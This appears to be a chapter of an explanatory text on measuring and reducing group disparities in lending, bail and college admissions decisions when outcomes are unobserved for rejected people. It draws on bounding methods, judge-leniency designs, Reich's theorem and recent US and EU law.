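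Awarding the higher grade removed the harm to strong pupils whose teachers had recognised their ability. But some teachers had graded more generously than others, so a pupil with a cautious teacher could still have a lower grade than an equally good pupil elsewhere. Pupils who thought their grade was too low could take an exam that autumn. The results could not show how accurate either set of grades had been, because the pupils who sat the exams had chosen to and had had several more months to prepare.

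## Measuring the disparity without guessing each outcome

Ofqual could at least test its method on 2019, when every pupil had a real grade. The bank in the loan example has no such year, because it has never lent to everyone who applied. But to compare its two groups, it only needs to know how many refused applicants in each would have repaid, not which ones. One approach is to report every disparity consistent with the records, given some limit on that total. Another is to estimate the total by comparing decision-makers who accept very different shares of similar people.

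### The range the records allow

Given the bank's records, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 28% to 100% for group L and, by the same arithmetic, from 57% (540/940) to 100% for group H. The gap could therefore be anything from 72 points in favour of group H to 43 points in favour of group L, so the records alone do not determine which group is worse off.

A limit on the share of refused people who would have repaid narrows the range considerably.

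| Refused people who would have repaid | True positive rate, H | True positive rate, L | Gap in favour of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 28% to 100% | −43 to 72 points |
| 20% to 40% | 77% to 87% | 49% to 66% | 11 to 38 points |
| 20% to 40%, same share in both groups | 77% to 87% | 49% to 66% | 21 to 28 points |

The true gap, 25.6 points, lies within all three ranges. The two true positive rates would be equal if refused people in group H would have repaid at 3.5 times the rate of refused people in group L. The predictions of 56% and 15%, which made the gap disappear when the bank filled in the missing outcomes, have a slightly higher ratio of about 3.7. Someone who knows how the bank works can judge whether such a ratio is plausible. It would be surprising here, since the bank used the same cutoff for everyone.

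The limits of 20% and 40% have to come from somewhere, though, and the range is only as credible as they are.

### Limits for each kind of file

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, set limits separately for each kind of applicant. The outcome they predict is default. For people with file x, they define

δ(x) = P(default | refused, x) − P(default | accepted, x),

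and the analyst chooses a lowest and a highest value for it. If both are zero, outcomes are missing at random. If the analyst allows every value that a probability can take, the result is the widest possible range, as in the first row of the table. Most uses fall between these extremes.

The default rate among everyone with file x is the rate among those accepted plus the refused share times δ(x), the difference between the default rates of the refused and the accepted. Suppose that 10% of borrowers with file x default, that the bank refused half the people with this file, and that the analyst thinks the refused are between one and two times as likely to default as the borrowers. Then δ(x) is between 0 and 10 points, and the default rate for everyone with the file is between 10% and 15%. Parcelling, a method used in credit scoring, makes a similar adjustment, but it uses a single multiplier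 and gives a single estimate.

The range of a true positive rate is harder to find when the analyst is testing a new model, because some of the people the model would accept also have hidden outcomes. Suppose a new model would accept 243 of group L's 270 known repayers and 100 of the 700 people the bank refused. As before, 20% to 40% of refused people would have repaid, and this range applies both to those the model accepts and to those it rejects. The rate is highest if 40 of the 100 and only 120 of the other 600 would have repaid, which gives 283/430, or 66%. It is lowest if 20 of the 100 and 240 of the other 600 would have repaid, which gives 263/530, or 50%. Rambachan and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find these extremes for any number of kinds of file. In simulations with 1,000 records, their estimates of the highest and lowest rates were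 within half a percentage point of the correct values on average.

The limits can also come from a second outcome that is known for everybody, as when Blattner and Nelson looked at refused mortgage applicants' other debts. Suppose that the two outcomes agree for 90% of borrowers, and that 5% of refused applicants fell behind on another debt. If the outcomes would also have agreed for 90% of the refused applicants, then between 5% and 15% of them would have defaulted on the mortgage. Nobody can check that assumption, and it may be wrong because people whom the bank turned down may miss card payments for different reasons.

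Neither kind of limit works for the applicants in the loan example who scored 0.3, because the bank accepted nobody like them. A limit on their repayment has to come from outside the bank's records.

### Personal loans in Australia

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the lender that Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova had also studied. About a third were funded, meaning that the bank approved the application and the applicant took the loan. Of the funded loans, 2.0% defaulted within five months.

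The first comparison was between two risk scores. One predicted default from funded loans alone. The other, more cautious score predicted the highest default risk possible if unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as funded ones with the same file. Nobody can check that assumption, yet if the bank funded only the third of applications with the lowest risk, switching between the scores would change its decision on 10.1% of all applications.

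They then asked whether the ordinary score is less accurate for applicants with below-median incomes. Squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, assuming missing at random | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| AUC, assuming missing at random | 0.616 | 0.603 |
| AUC, if unfunded applicants are up to 1.25 times as likely to default | 0.581 to 0.654 | 0.567 to 0.653 |

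The error is 24% higher for lower-income applicants. The possible ranges of error for the two groups begin to overlap only if unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same file. This is a demanding test of the disparity because it compares the best case for one group with the worst case for the other. There was no disparity to begin with in AUC, which measures only how well the score ranks people.

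The two measures may disagree because the score's probabilities are poorly scaled. If about 2% of the people in the test data defaulted, a score that gave everyone a 2% risk would have a squared error of about 0.02. Errors of 0.136 and 0.169 mean that the score often predicts far too much risk. It could overestimate risk more for one income group than the other while ranking both equally well.

The application also assumes that unfunded people are never safer than funded people with the same file. But Kallus and Zhou noted that people with good credit probably have more offers, and that some loan requests went unfunded because the applicant borrowed elsewhere. Allowing for this would widen the ranges.

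### Whether a fairer rule exists

Regulators often care less about the exact size of a disparity than about whether the decision-maker could have avoided it. Under US employment law, for example, it matters whether an alternative with less effect on a protected group would serve the employer equally well. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study this question when many outcomes are missing. They describe each decision rule by three numbers: its share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. One rule beats another if it does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. The rules that no other rule beats make up the fairness-accuracy frontier.

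Hidden outcomes affect the error rates of both the current rule and every challenger, so comparing separate best and worst cases for each rule is not enough. Liu and colleagues assume that every hidden outcome agrees with the current rule's decision, so that the current rule makes no mistakes on people whose outcomes were not observed. This is the hardest case for a challenger, so a challenger that does better than the current rule here does better whatever the hidden outcomes are.

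Suppose that groups H and L each include 100 people with the same kind of file, and that the current rule accepts them all. In each group, the bank lent to 60 people, and 55 of them defaulted. If the other 40 would all have repaid, accepting everyone makes 55 mistakes and refusing everyone makes 45. If the 40 would all have defaulted, the figures are 95 and 5. Refusing these applicants therefore prevents at least 10 mistakes in each group and leaves the gap in acceptance rates unchanged. But if only 45 of the 60 had defaulted, the current rule would make fewer mistakes in the case where the other 40 would all have repaid, so we could not prove from the data that refusing was better.

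Liu and colleagues prove that if the current rule is off the frontier under every way of filling in the missing outcomes, a single alternative rule improves accuracy for both groups in all of them without widening the difference in acceptance rates. They also show how to find the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement. This rule can be applied without knowing anyone's group.

Under the proof, reversing the decision for one kind of file is certain to help only if more than half of all the people with that file have a recorded outcome that contradicts the rule. A lender that accepted fewer than half of the applicants for each kind of file could therefore never find such an alternative, however poor its rule was. The method also needs records of both repayers and defaulters for every kind of file. It measures fairness by the gap in acceptance rates, which can be calculated without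 outcomes, so a regulator cannot use it to learn whether the groups' true positive rates could be closer.

If outcomes are missing at random, Liu and colleagues can estimate the whole frontier for any measure of accuracy or fairness and test whether a given rule lies on it. Their paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026. A test that does not require the missing-at-random assumption is still in progress, as are the first applications to real data.

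### Judges who release more people than others

The ranges above are wide mainly because the bank refused so many people. If another lender with similar applicants refused only a tenth of them, we would have to assume much less about the missing outcomes. Courts sometimes allow this kind of comparison. In New York City, a bail judge decides shortly after an arrest whether the defendant will be free until trial. A rota determines which judge is on duty, so judges in the same courtroom at similar times see similar defendants. Some judges release many more of them than others do.

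*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studies 595,186 cases that came before 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. The outcome is misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before trial. Release corresponds to acceptance in the loan example, and a qualified defendant is one who would not commit misconduct if released.

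Among white defendants, 20.4% were free before trial and committed misconduct, and judges detained another 23.3%. The share who would have committed misconduct if everyone had been free is therefore between 20.4% and 43.7%. For Black defendants, it is between 23.1% and 53.6%. If a judge releases 90% of a random sample of defendants, only a tenth of the outcomes are hidden, so the range for the misconduct rate is 10 percentage points wide. Because the sample is random, that range also applies to the defendants of stricter judges.

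Arnold and colleagues used such judges to calculate how much more often judges release white defendants than Black defendants who would behave the same way. The difference was between 2 and 9 percentage points using release rates of 80%, and between 4 and 7 using release rates of 90%. Neither range depends on a guess about any individual defendant.

"Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions" gets a single figure by imagining a "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone, so that the misconduct rate among released defendants is the rate for all defendants. No judge in New York releases everyone, but the misconduct rate among released defendants tends to rise with the judge's leniency, and an analyst can extend the trend. Suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct from 25%, 28% and 31% of the people they release. Each extra 10 points of leniency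 adds 3 points, so a judge who released everyone would see 34%. Repeating this for each group gives the groups' base rates, which supply the denominators missing from the judges' true and false positive rates.

### How judges treated similar defendants

Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Within the same court and period, the difference was 6.8 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues estimated how much of this difference remains between defendants who would behave the same way. They averaged the gap among people who would commit misconduct and the gap among people who would not, weighting the two by how common misconduct is overall. Their estimate depends somewhat on the curve they use to extend the trend.

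| Curve through the judges' figures | Misconduct rate if all were free, white | Misconduct rate if all were free, Black | Release gap between similar defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Flexible (local linear) | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

The flexible curve gives the smallest gap, which is the paper's main estimate. By that estimate, 62% of the difference in release rates remains between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way, and the rest reflects a higher rate of misconduct among Black defendants. Given a white misconduct rate of 34.6%, the gap would be zero only if the Black rate were 51.6%. That difference of 17 points is almost twice the estimated one.

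Controlling for criminal record and type of charge, as many studies do, cuts the 4.2-point gap to 3.5 points. Arnold and colleagues consider these controls a mistake because judges' reliance on criminal records may help produce the gap.

They call the gap disparate impact, and it does not show that judges were prejudiced. Judges who used accurate predictions and the same cutoff for everyone would also produce a gap if average risk differed between groups, for the reasons Reich and others described. Using a second model, they find evidence of both racial bias and accurate statistical prediction. In that model, judges have less precise information about Black defendants, which makes the gap smaller. Groups W and P showed the same pattern, in which a decision-maker who accepts most people tends to favour the group it knows less about.

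Misconduct is an imperfect outcome, because heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods can raise the number of recorded arrests. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their estimate as the disparity added by the bail decision, holding fixed everything that happened before that decision.

### Testing the assumptions

The method first requires a rota that assigns judges without regard to the case. If lenient judges got easier cases, their defendants would not resemble everyone else's. Arnold and colleagues tested whether defendants' recorded traits predicted how lenient their judge was, and found no clear evidence that they did. The joint test gave a p-value of 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of a problem. The result for Black defendants is close enough to 0.05 to leave some doubt, although the differences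 are tiny. In a later version of the data, no recorded trait was associated with a difference of more than 0.05 percentage points in the judge's release rate. The test cannot detect differences in unrecorded traits, but a rota that ignores the cases is unlikely to sort people by those either.

The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. This assumption could fail because 14.4% of defendants got out by paying bail, and a judge who sets a higher sum might give them a stronger reason to return to court. Arnold and colleagues say that nobody can test the assumption fully, but they cite two studies that found no separate effect of the bail amount on defendants' outcomes.

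The last requirement is that the trend continue in the same way beyond the most lenient judges. To check this, the researchers predicted misconduct from each defendant's recorded data. Because the prediction exists for detained defendants too, they could hide it for that group, extend the trend from released defendants, and compare the result with the true average prediction for all defendants. The flexible curve came close for both groups. The true average fell inside the 95% confidence interval for Black defendants and just outside it for white defendants. This is good evidence that the curve works for the part of risk that appears in the files. It is weaker evidence for anything judges notice in the courtroom and do not write down, which might change more sharply among defendants whom even lenient judges detain.

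### The gap in an algorithm's recommendations

Courts increasingly give judges a computer's risk predictions, and the same approach can measure disparities in those predictions. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) trained a machine-learning model on released defendants in the New York data, using the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. The model recommended release for defendants whose predicted risk was below a cutoff, set so that it would release 73% of defendants, the same share the judges released.

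An algorithm's recommendations differ from the judges' decisions, so calculating its error rates requires a second unobserved number for each group, besides the base rate. This number is the share of all defendants in the group who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. Arnold and colleagues estimated it by the same method, extending the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. The other numbers in the calculation are on record.

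| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |

The algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who would behave the same way, which is 76% of the raw 10.4-point difference. A simpler model, similar to the checklists that many courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points. The gap persisted over a wide range of cutoffs and lost statistical significance only when the algorithm would release nearly everyone.

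The 7.9 points combine two gaps of very different sizes. Dividing the second row of the table by the first shows that the algorithm would release 65% of white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49% of such Black defendants. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the published figures imply release rates of about 85% for white defendants and 83% for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues report that only the gap among people who would commit misconduct is statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone who cares about equality of opportunity, which compares only true positive rates, would therefore see little evidence of a problem. The larger gap matters to someone who thinks that people who would commit misconduct also deserve equal treatment.

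### Removing the gap

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, extend the approach from measuring a gap to removing it. They consider scores that add up a person's characteristics with a weight on each, as most bail checklists do. The gap in average score between Black and white defendants with the same actual outcome is then

gap = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … ,

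where β is the weight on each characteristic and Γ is how much more common that characteristic is among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a previous felony conviction is 9 points more common among Black defendants with the same outcome, perhaps because of past policing, and that it adds 0.1 to the risk score. It then contributes 0.9 points to the gap.

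To remove the gap, the analyst subtracts Γ from each characteristic for Black defendants before fitting the model. In the illustration, a previous conviction would count as 0.91 instead of 1 for a Black defendant, and no conviction as −0.09 instead of 0. Any score that adds up the adjusted characteristics has no gap. To calculate Γ, the analyst needs only a few averages that involve the hidden outcomes. The analyst can estimate these averages from differences in the judges' leniency, without predicting any one person's outcome.

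In an earlier version of the paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) tested this on 567,687 cases and 265 judges. An ordinary model with 12 characteristics, fitted to released defendants, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same outcome. The adjusted model removed the gap and reduced the squared error by 12.1%.

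Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes. The correction alone cut the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the gap. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly. The ordinary model was also a weak baseline, since its squared error of 0.24 was about the same as that of predicting the average rate of misconduct for every defendant.

The adjusted gap is exactly zero only if the estimates are right. Depending on the curve used, the estimated gap ranged only from 2.4 to 2.7 points in the ordinary model, but from 2.1 to 4.2 in the model that corrects for missing outcomes. An adjustment based on the wrong curve would leave some gap, but the calculated gap would still be zero. Because the groups' rates of misconduct differ, a score without this gap generally can't also be calibrated. The method uses each defendant's race, which Arnold and colleagues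 warn could be illegal in the United States even when done to reduce a disparity.

### Where few people are accepted

In New York, Arnold and colleagues found that correcting for missing outcomes raised the algorithm's measured gap by only 1.2 points, from about 6.7 using released defendants alone to 7.9, and the difference was barely statistically significant. They also found that an adjustment based only on released defendants left gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 points in the risk scores. An analyst might conclude that missing outcomes matter less for fairness than the theory suggests.

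But New York judges released 73% of defendants. By Valdrighi and colleagues' formula, an average error of 15 points distorts a group's base rate by only 4 points when 27% of outcomes are missing, compared with 10.5 points in group L. The New York algorithm was also new, so its decisions differed from the judges' for some of the people they had released, and those people's outcomes could reveal some of its errors. For the judges' own decisions, the same shortcut would always show a gap of zero. The finding is therefore reassuring mainly for new models in systems that accept most people.

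Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers is also less reliable when acceptance rates are low. Suppose the bank's loan officers see similar applicants, and some accept 20% of group L while others accept 30%, all choosing only people who score 0.9. Both kinds of officer would see 10% of their borrowers default. A straight line through these figures gives a 10% default rate if the bank accepted everyone, but the true rate is 52%. The bank would conclude that 900 of the 1,000 applicants in group L were qualified, and would estimate its true positive rate for the group at 30% when it was 56%.

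Without a fitted curve, the officers' records give only a range for a group's base rate. Rambachan and colleagues show how to combine the ranges from many decision-makers and keep the tightest limits, without assuming a shape for the trend. But if the most lenient officer accepts 40% of group L, the other 60% have no observed outcomes, so the range from that officer's records is 60 points wide.

An automated lender that applies one score and one cutoff to everybody has no officers of differing leniency to compare, and it never lends to people below the cutoff. Arnold and colleagues suggest that an abrupt change of policy or price could replace the comparison between officers, provided that the change had nothing to do with who was applying. A bank that once lowered its cutoff for a few months would learn something about the people it accepted in that period, but nothing about applicants below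 the lower cutoff.

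## Lower cutoffs or better information

Once the bank has estimated how many qualified people it refuses in each group, it can try to close the gap between the groups. It could accept people from group L with lower scores, or learn more about people in that group so that more of the qualified ones get high scores. Reich proved that any lender who closes the gap must do at least one of these.

### Reich's theorem

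The proof appears in Reich (2021), *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the paper on regression toward group averages. It assumes that the groups have different base rates and that the lender makes some mistakes of both kinds in each group. Suppose that qualified people in group L, which has the lower base rate, are at least as likely to get a loan as qualified people in group H. Then at least one of two statements is true:

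- Group L is over-represented among the people accepted, meaning that its share of them is larger than its share of the qualified.
- The lender's decisions are more accurate for group L, with a higher negative predictive value and a positive predictive value at least as high.

The proof counts the same people in two ways. Let a be the share of a group that the lender accepts and p the group's base rate. The qualified people whom the lender accepts make up a × PPV of the group, and also p × TPR, so

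TPR = PPV × a/p.

In the same way, the qualified people whom the lender refuses make up (1 − a)(1 − NPV) of the group, and also p(1 − TPR), so

1 − NPV = p(1 − TPR)/(1 − a).

Now suppose that group L is not over-represented, so that a/p, the number of acceptances per qualified applicant, is no higher in group L than in group H. By the first formula, group L can match group H's true positive rate only if its positive predictive value is at least as high. Because p is lower in group L, a must be lower too, so the lender refuses a larger share of the group. If group L's true positive rate is at least as high as group H's, its 1 − TPR is no larger. Its p is smaller and its 1 − a is larger, so by the second formula its 1 − NPV is smaller and its negative predictive value is higher.

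In the loan example, group L makes up 33% of accepted applicants (300 of 900) but 42% of qualified ones (480 of 1,140), so it is not over-represented. The bank also doesn't predict group L more accurately, since the predictive values are 90% and 70% in both groups. The theorem therefore implies that group L has the lower true positive rate, and the rates are indeed 56% for group L and 82% for the other group.

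Meeting one of the conditions does not guarantee equal rates. With a cutoff of −1 in Reich's normal example, group L makes up 37% of accepted applicants and 32% of qualified applicants, yet the lender accepts 88% of group L's qualified members and 97.5% of group H's.

Reich also shows that better prediction alone cannot equalise both error rates. If group L is not over-represented, matching group H's true positive rate requires accepted people in group L to repay at least as often as those in group H, while matching its false positive rate requires them to repay less often. Reich thinks this matters little in lending, where there is no obvious need for future defaulters in the two groups to have equal chances of a loan.

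### A lower cutoff for one group

The bank would have to make about 410 more loans to match group H's true positive rate if it chose at random among the 700 people it refuses in group L, and only 123 of those borrowers would repay.

A real lender would do better than the bank in the loan example, which can only choose at random because everyone it refuses has the same score, 0.3. Real scores take many values, so a bank that lowers its cutoff starts with the people just below it. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 6, a loan to someone who scores 0.8 loses 0.4 on average, while a loan to someone who scores 0.3 loses 3.9. Suppose a finer score showed that 154 of the 700 had about an 80% chance of repaying. Lending to them would add about 123 repaid loans and only 31 defaults.

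The table compares these options with one that uses more data. Suppose the bank asks the 700 people for their rent records and now considers 136 of them safe, of whom 123 would repay.

| | Today | Lower cutoff, original score | Lower cutoff, finer score | Rent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to group L | 300 | 710 | 454 | 436 |
| Repaid | 270 | 393 | 393 | 393 |
| Defaulted | 30 | 317 | 61 | 43 |
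| True positive rate, group L | 56.3% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| Bank's profit from both groups | 270 | −1,329 | 207 | 315 |

With the finer score, the lower cutoff costs the bank about a quarter of its profit instead of ruining it. But the bank then refuses someone in group H who scores 0.8 and accepts someone in group L with the same score.

In Reich's normal example, the lender accepts 29% of qualified people in group H at a cutoff of +1. To accept the same share of qualified people in group L, it would have to lower that group's cutoff to about 0.34. It would then accept 9% of group L instead of 2%, and the qualified share of those accepted would fall from 91% to 77%.

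### More data on one group

The rent records raise group L's true positive rate and also the bank's profit, before subtracting the cost of collecting them. Group L is still not over-represented, since it makes up 42.08% of accepted applicants and 42.11% of qualified ones. The gap closes because the bank now predicts group L more accurately. Accepted applicants still repay 90% of the time, but 85% of refusals in group L are now correct, compared with 70% in group H.

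This works because the bank collects rent records only from group L. If it also collected them from the people it refuses in group H, and the records were equally informative, it would find about 70 of that group's 120 missed repayers. Group H's true positive rate would rise to 92%. Both groups would gain, and the gap would shrink from 26 points to about 11.

The normal example gives a similar result. If better data explained 80% of the variance in ability in group L instead of 50%, that group's scores would spread further from its average of −1. At a cutoff of +1, the share of its qualified members who pass would rise from about 9% to 23%, compared with 29% in group H. Reich describes the two rates as approximately equal, which is accurate for a cutoff of −1, where both are about 98%, but less so for +1, where the data would have to explain about 92% of the variance in group L for the rates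 to match. If the data improved to 80% for both groups, the rates would be 42% in group H and 23% in group L. Qualified people in group H would then be 1.8 times as likely to pass as those in group L, down from 3.4 times, though the gap in percentage points would hardly change.

### Reich's experiment

Reich compared the two remedies on the US household survey that Reich and Vijaykumar had used, again predicting whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. Group H was the 55% of people who had studied beyond high school, and group L was everyone else. About 93% of group H and about 89% of group L paid. Reich built the scores on part of the sample and tested them on the rest.

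Reich compared three schemes:

- **Blind prediction.** The lender scores everybody on total assets, total debt and monthly income, and uses one cutoff.
- **Affirmative action.** The lender uses the same scores but lowers group L's cutoff until its true positive rate matches group H's.
- **Affirmative information.** The lender keeps one cutoff but scores group L with a much larger set of variables, including details of household finances, family structure, whether the household had enough food and whether it took part in social programmes.

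Borrowers repaid more often under affirmative information than under affirmative action at every cutoff. Affirmative action helped group L more at first because it closed the gap by design. The extra data also raised group L's true positive rate at many cutoffs, but by less.

The order changed when Reich let the lender respond. The simulated lender chose new cutoffs under each scheme to maximise the number of repaid loans minus k times the number of defaults. Under affirmative action, the lender became stricter with group H, so the two groups ended up equal, with a modest gain for group L and a loss for group H. Once a default cost about 45 times what a repaid loan earned, the lender could not make a profit and stopped lending. Under affirmative information, group H's true positive rate hardly changed, and group L's was higher than under affirmative action for all but the lowest values of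 k.

Reich cautions that collecting data generally costs money, which the simulation leaves out, and that the extra data may help less when the cutoff is well below the average score. Better data spread scores out, which lifts more of group L above a high cutoff but pushes more of it below a low one. The second caveat may apply to ordinary lenders, since at the loan example's cost ratio of six to one, the cutoff is 0.86, below the average repayment rate of both groups in the survey.

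The improvement in prediction was also small. The mean squared error for group L fell from 0.098 to 0.092. Giving everyone in group L a score of 0.89 would produce an error of about 0.098, so the original three variables gave almost no information about who in the group would pay, and the richer data gave only a little. Such a small improvement still had a visible effect, which is encouraging for the remedy. But the survey recorded whether everyone paid their bills, so Reich could train the richer model on all kinds of people, while a lender would have only its own borrowers' records. The closest evidence from real lending is still Blattner and Nelson's estimate that equally precise credit scores would nearly halve the approval gap for minority mortgage applicants.

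### Colleges that dropped the test

Many American colleges have tried the reverse of affirmative information by no longer requiring the SAT or ACT, partly to admit more disadvantaged students. The University of California settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to consider the scores at all through 2025. Critics of the tests point to racial gaps in scores and the cost of preparation. Supporters answer that without scores, colleges will have more trouble recognising capable students from schools they don't know.

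*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2021) models both arguments. A college with a fixed number of places wants able students and a diverse class. Skill has the same distribution in a privileged and a disadvantaged group, and the college sees several signals of it, such as grades, recommendation letters and a test score. The college can correct for a signal that is too low on average for one group, but not for one that is noisier for that group. In the model, letters and transcripts are much noisier for disadvantaged students and the test is only somewhat noisier, so removing the test tends to make the best disadvantaged students harder to identify. But some students never take the test, because of its cost or other barriers, and they cannot apply to a college that requires it.

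Dropping a test requirement lets more students apply but gives the college less information about them. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that for every ten poor students who score college-ready on the SAT or ACT, another five would score that high but take neither test. Suppose 300 strong students from poor families want to attend a college, and 200 of them have taken a test. If the college requires scores and recognises half of the strong students who apply, it admits 100. If it drops the requirement, all 300 can apply, and it admits more than 100 as long as it recognises more than a third of them without scores. It would admit 120 if it recognised 40%, and 75 if it recognised 25%.

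Garg and colleagues add competition for places. When everyone has access to the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of the admitted class, while diversity may rise or fall. When access is unequal, dropping the test can improve both, worsen both, or improve one and worsen the other, depending on how informative the rest of the application is and how many more people apply. Using application and transcript records from the University of Texas at Austin, they found realistic settings where dropping the test improved every measure and others where it worsened every measure.

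The number of new applicants can be large. After the University of California, Berkeley, dropped its test requirement for graduate study, applications from under-represented minorities rose by 42% for doctoral programmes and 82% for academic master's programmes, while graduate applications overall rose by 19%. These figures cover one pandemic year, so the policy may not explain all of the increase, and they measure applications rather than admissions.

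Several selective colleges have since started requiring test scores again. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology restored its requirement in 2022, arguing that scores helped it find well-prepared students whose schools offered few advanced courses. Dartmouth did so in 2024, after a group of its professors found that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them get in. These applicants had compared their scores with those of all admitted students, while the admissions office judged scores in light of an applicant's school. Yale, Brown, Harvard, Caltech and the University of Texas at Austin also brought back test requirements in 2024, and Princeton announced in 2025 that it would too.

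Texas reported that students who chose to submit scores earned first-semester averages 0.86 points higher than those who did not, after allowing for class rank and high school grades. Students with good scores are more likely to submit them, so this figure supports the view that scores predict grades but is weak evidence about access. The study of Ivy-Plus colleges by Friedman and colleagues is better evidence that scores are informative.

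By Reich's argument, highly selective colleges should benefit most from better information, because their cutoffs are very high. They also have staff who can read a score in context. The case for requiring a test is weaker at colleges that admit most applicants, or where the requirement would deter many qualified students from applying. A free test that every pupil takes at school would avoid much of the conflict, since it removes the barrier and keeps the information.

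### What American law allows

US law treats the two remedies very differently. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex and some other characteristics, so a lender cannot set a lower cutoff for Black applicants or for women. Reich's groups were based on education, which the Act doesn't protect, but the same experiment with racial groups would raise legal problems. Collecting affirmative information could also break the law if a lender used race to choose whom to investigate further. A lender can more safely request the same additional data from everyone with a thin credit file, or everyone who narrowly misses the cutoff, even if many of them belong to one group.

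For many years there was an exception for special purpose credit programs, in which a lender offers credit on easier terms to people whom ordinary lending serves badly. The federal government has largely withdrawn its support for them. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule published on 22 April 2026 prohibits for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies. The rule amends Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, believes the rule practically ends such programs at for-profit lenders. In August, seven federal agencies also rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programs, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

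Colleges face a similar limit. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful, so a college can no longer give an applicant an advantage for belonging to a racial group. The Court said a college may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if the college connects it to that person's character or abilities. In the terms of Reich's theorem, the ruling prohibits lower cutoffs by race but still allows colleges to use better information about individuals. These constitutional limits bind governments more directly than private lenders, but according to the legal analysis on Mondaq, the CFPB cited the ruling in support of its restrictions on credit programmes.

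### Disparate impact and less discriminatory alternatives

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can also be illegal because of its effects, as in the Duke Power case, unless it serves a legitimate business need. Even if it does serve one, applicants can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would meet the need with a smaller effect on the protected group.

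The bank in the loan example could probably show such a need, because its score is calibrated and its cutoff follows from its costs. The dispute would then be about alternatives. A lower cutoff for group L would be a poor alternative because it would reduce profit and treat people differently by group. Collecting rent records from every refused applicant would be much better, if the records cost little to collect, because it would raise the bank's profit and narrow the gap.

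Missing outcomes make it harder to find alternative models. A lender that compares models using only borrowers' records could choose the wrong one. The method of Liu and colleagues avoids that risk, but it often finds no alternative when a lender refuses most applicants.

The federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact in credit. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the CFPB's new rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, expressly removes it from Regulation B. In *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, Husch Blackwell notes that the CFPB had never before held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. The CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it essentially unchanged. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the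 Federal Trade Commission, which also polices unfair lending, stopped enforcing disparate impact in August.

Lenders still face some legal risk after the change. Mondaq advises them to keep analysing disparate impact, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. The Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Courts may also overturn the CFPB's rule. NCLC describes a suit against it in the federal court for the District of Columbia, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second on 29 October. The plaintiffs in the second suit, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts, are challenging the rule's removal of disparate impact, its limits on credit programs and its narrowing of the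 ban on discouraging people from applying.

For now, a car loan or credit card lender has much less reason under federal law to look for a less discriminatory alternative. It may still have a commercial reason, because better information about group L can increase its profit. Lowering the cutoff can't do so if the lender has already chosen the most profitable one.

### The European Union's AI Act

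The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts stricter duties on companies that build or use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect fraud, and systems that decide on admission to education. The European Commission gives automated review of applications, transcripts and test scores as an example of the latter.

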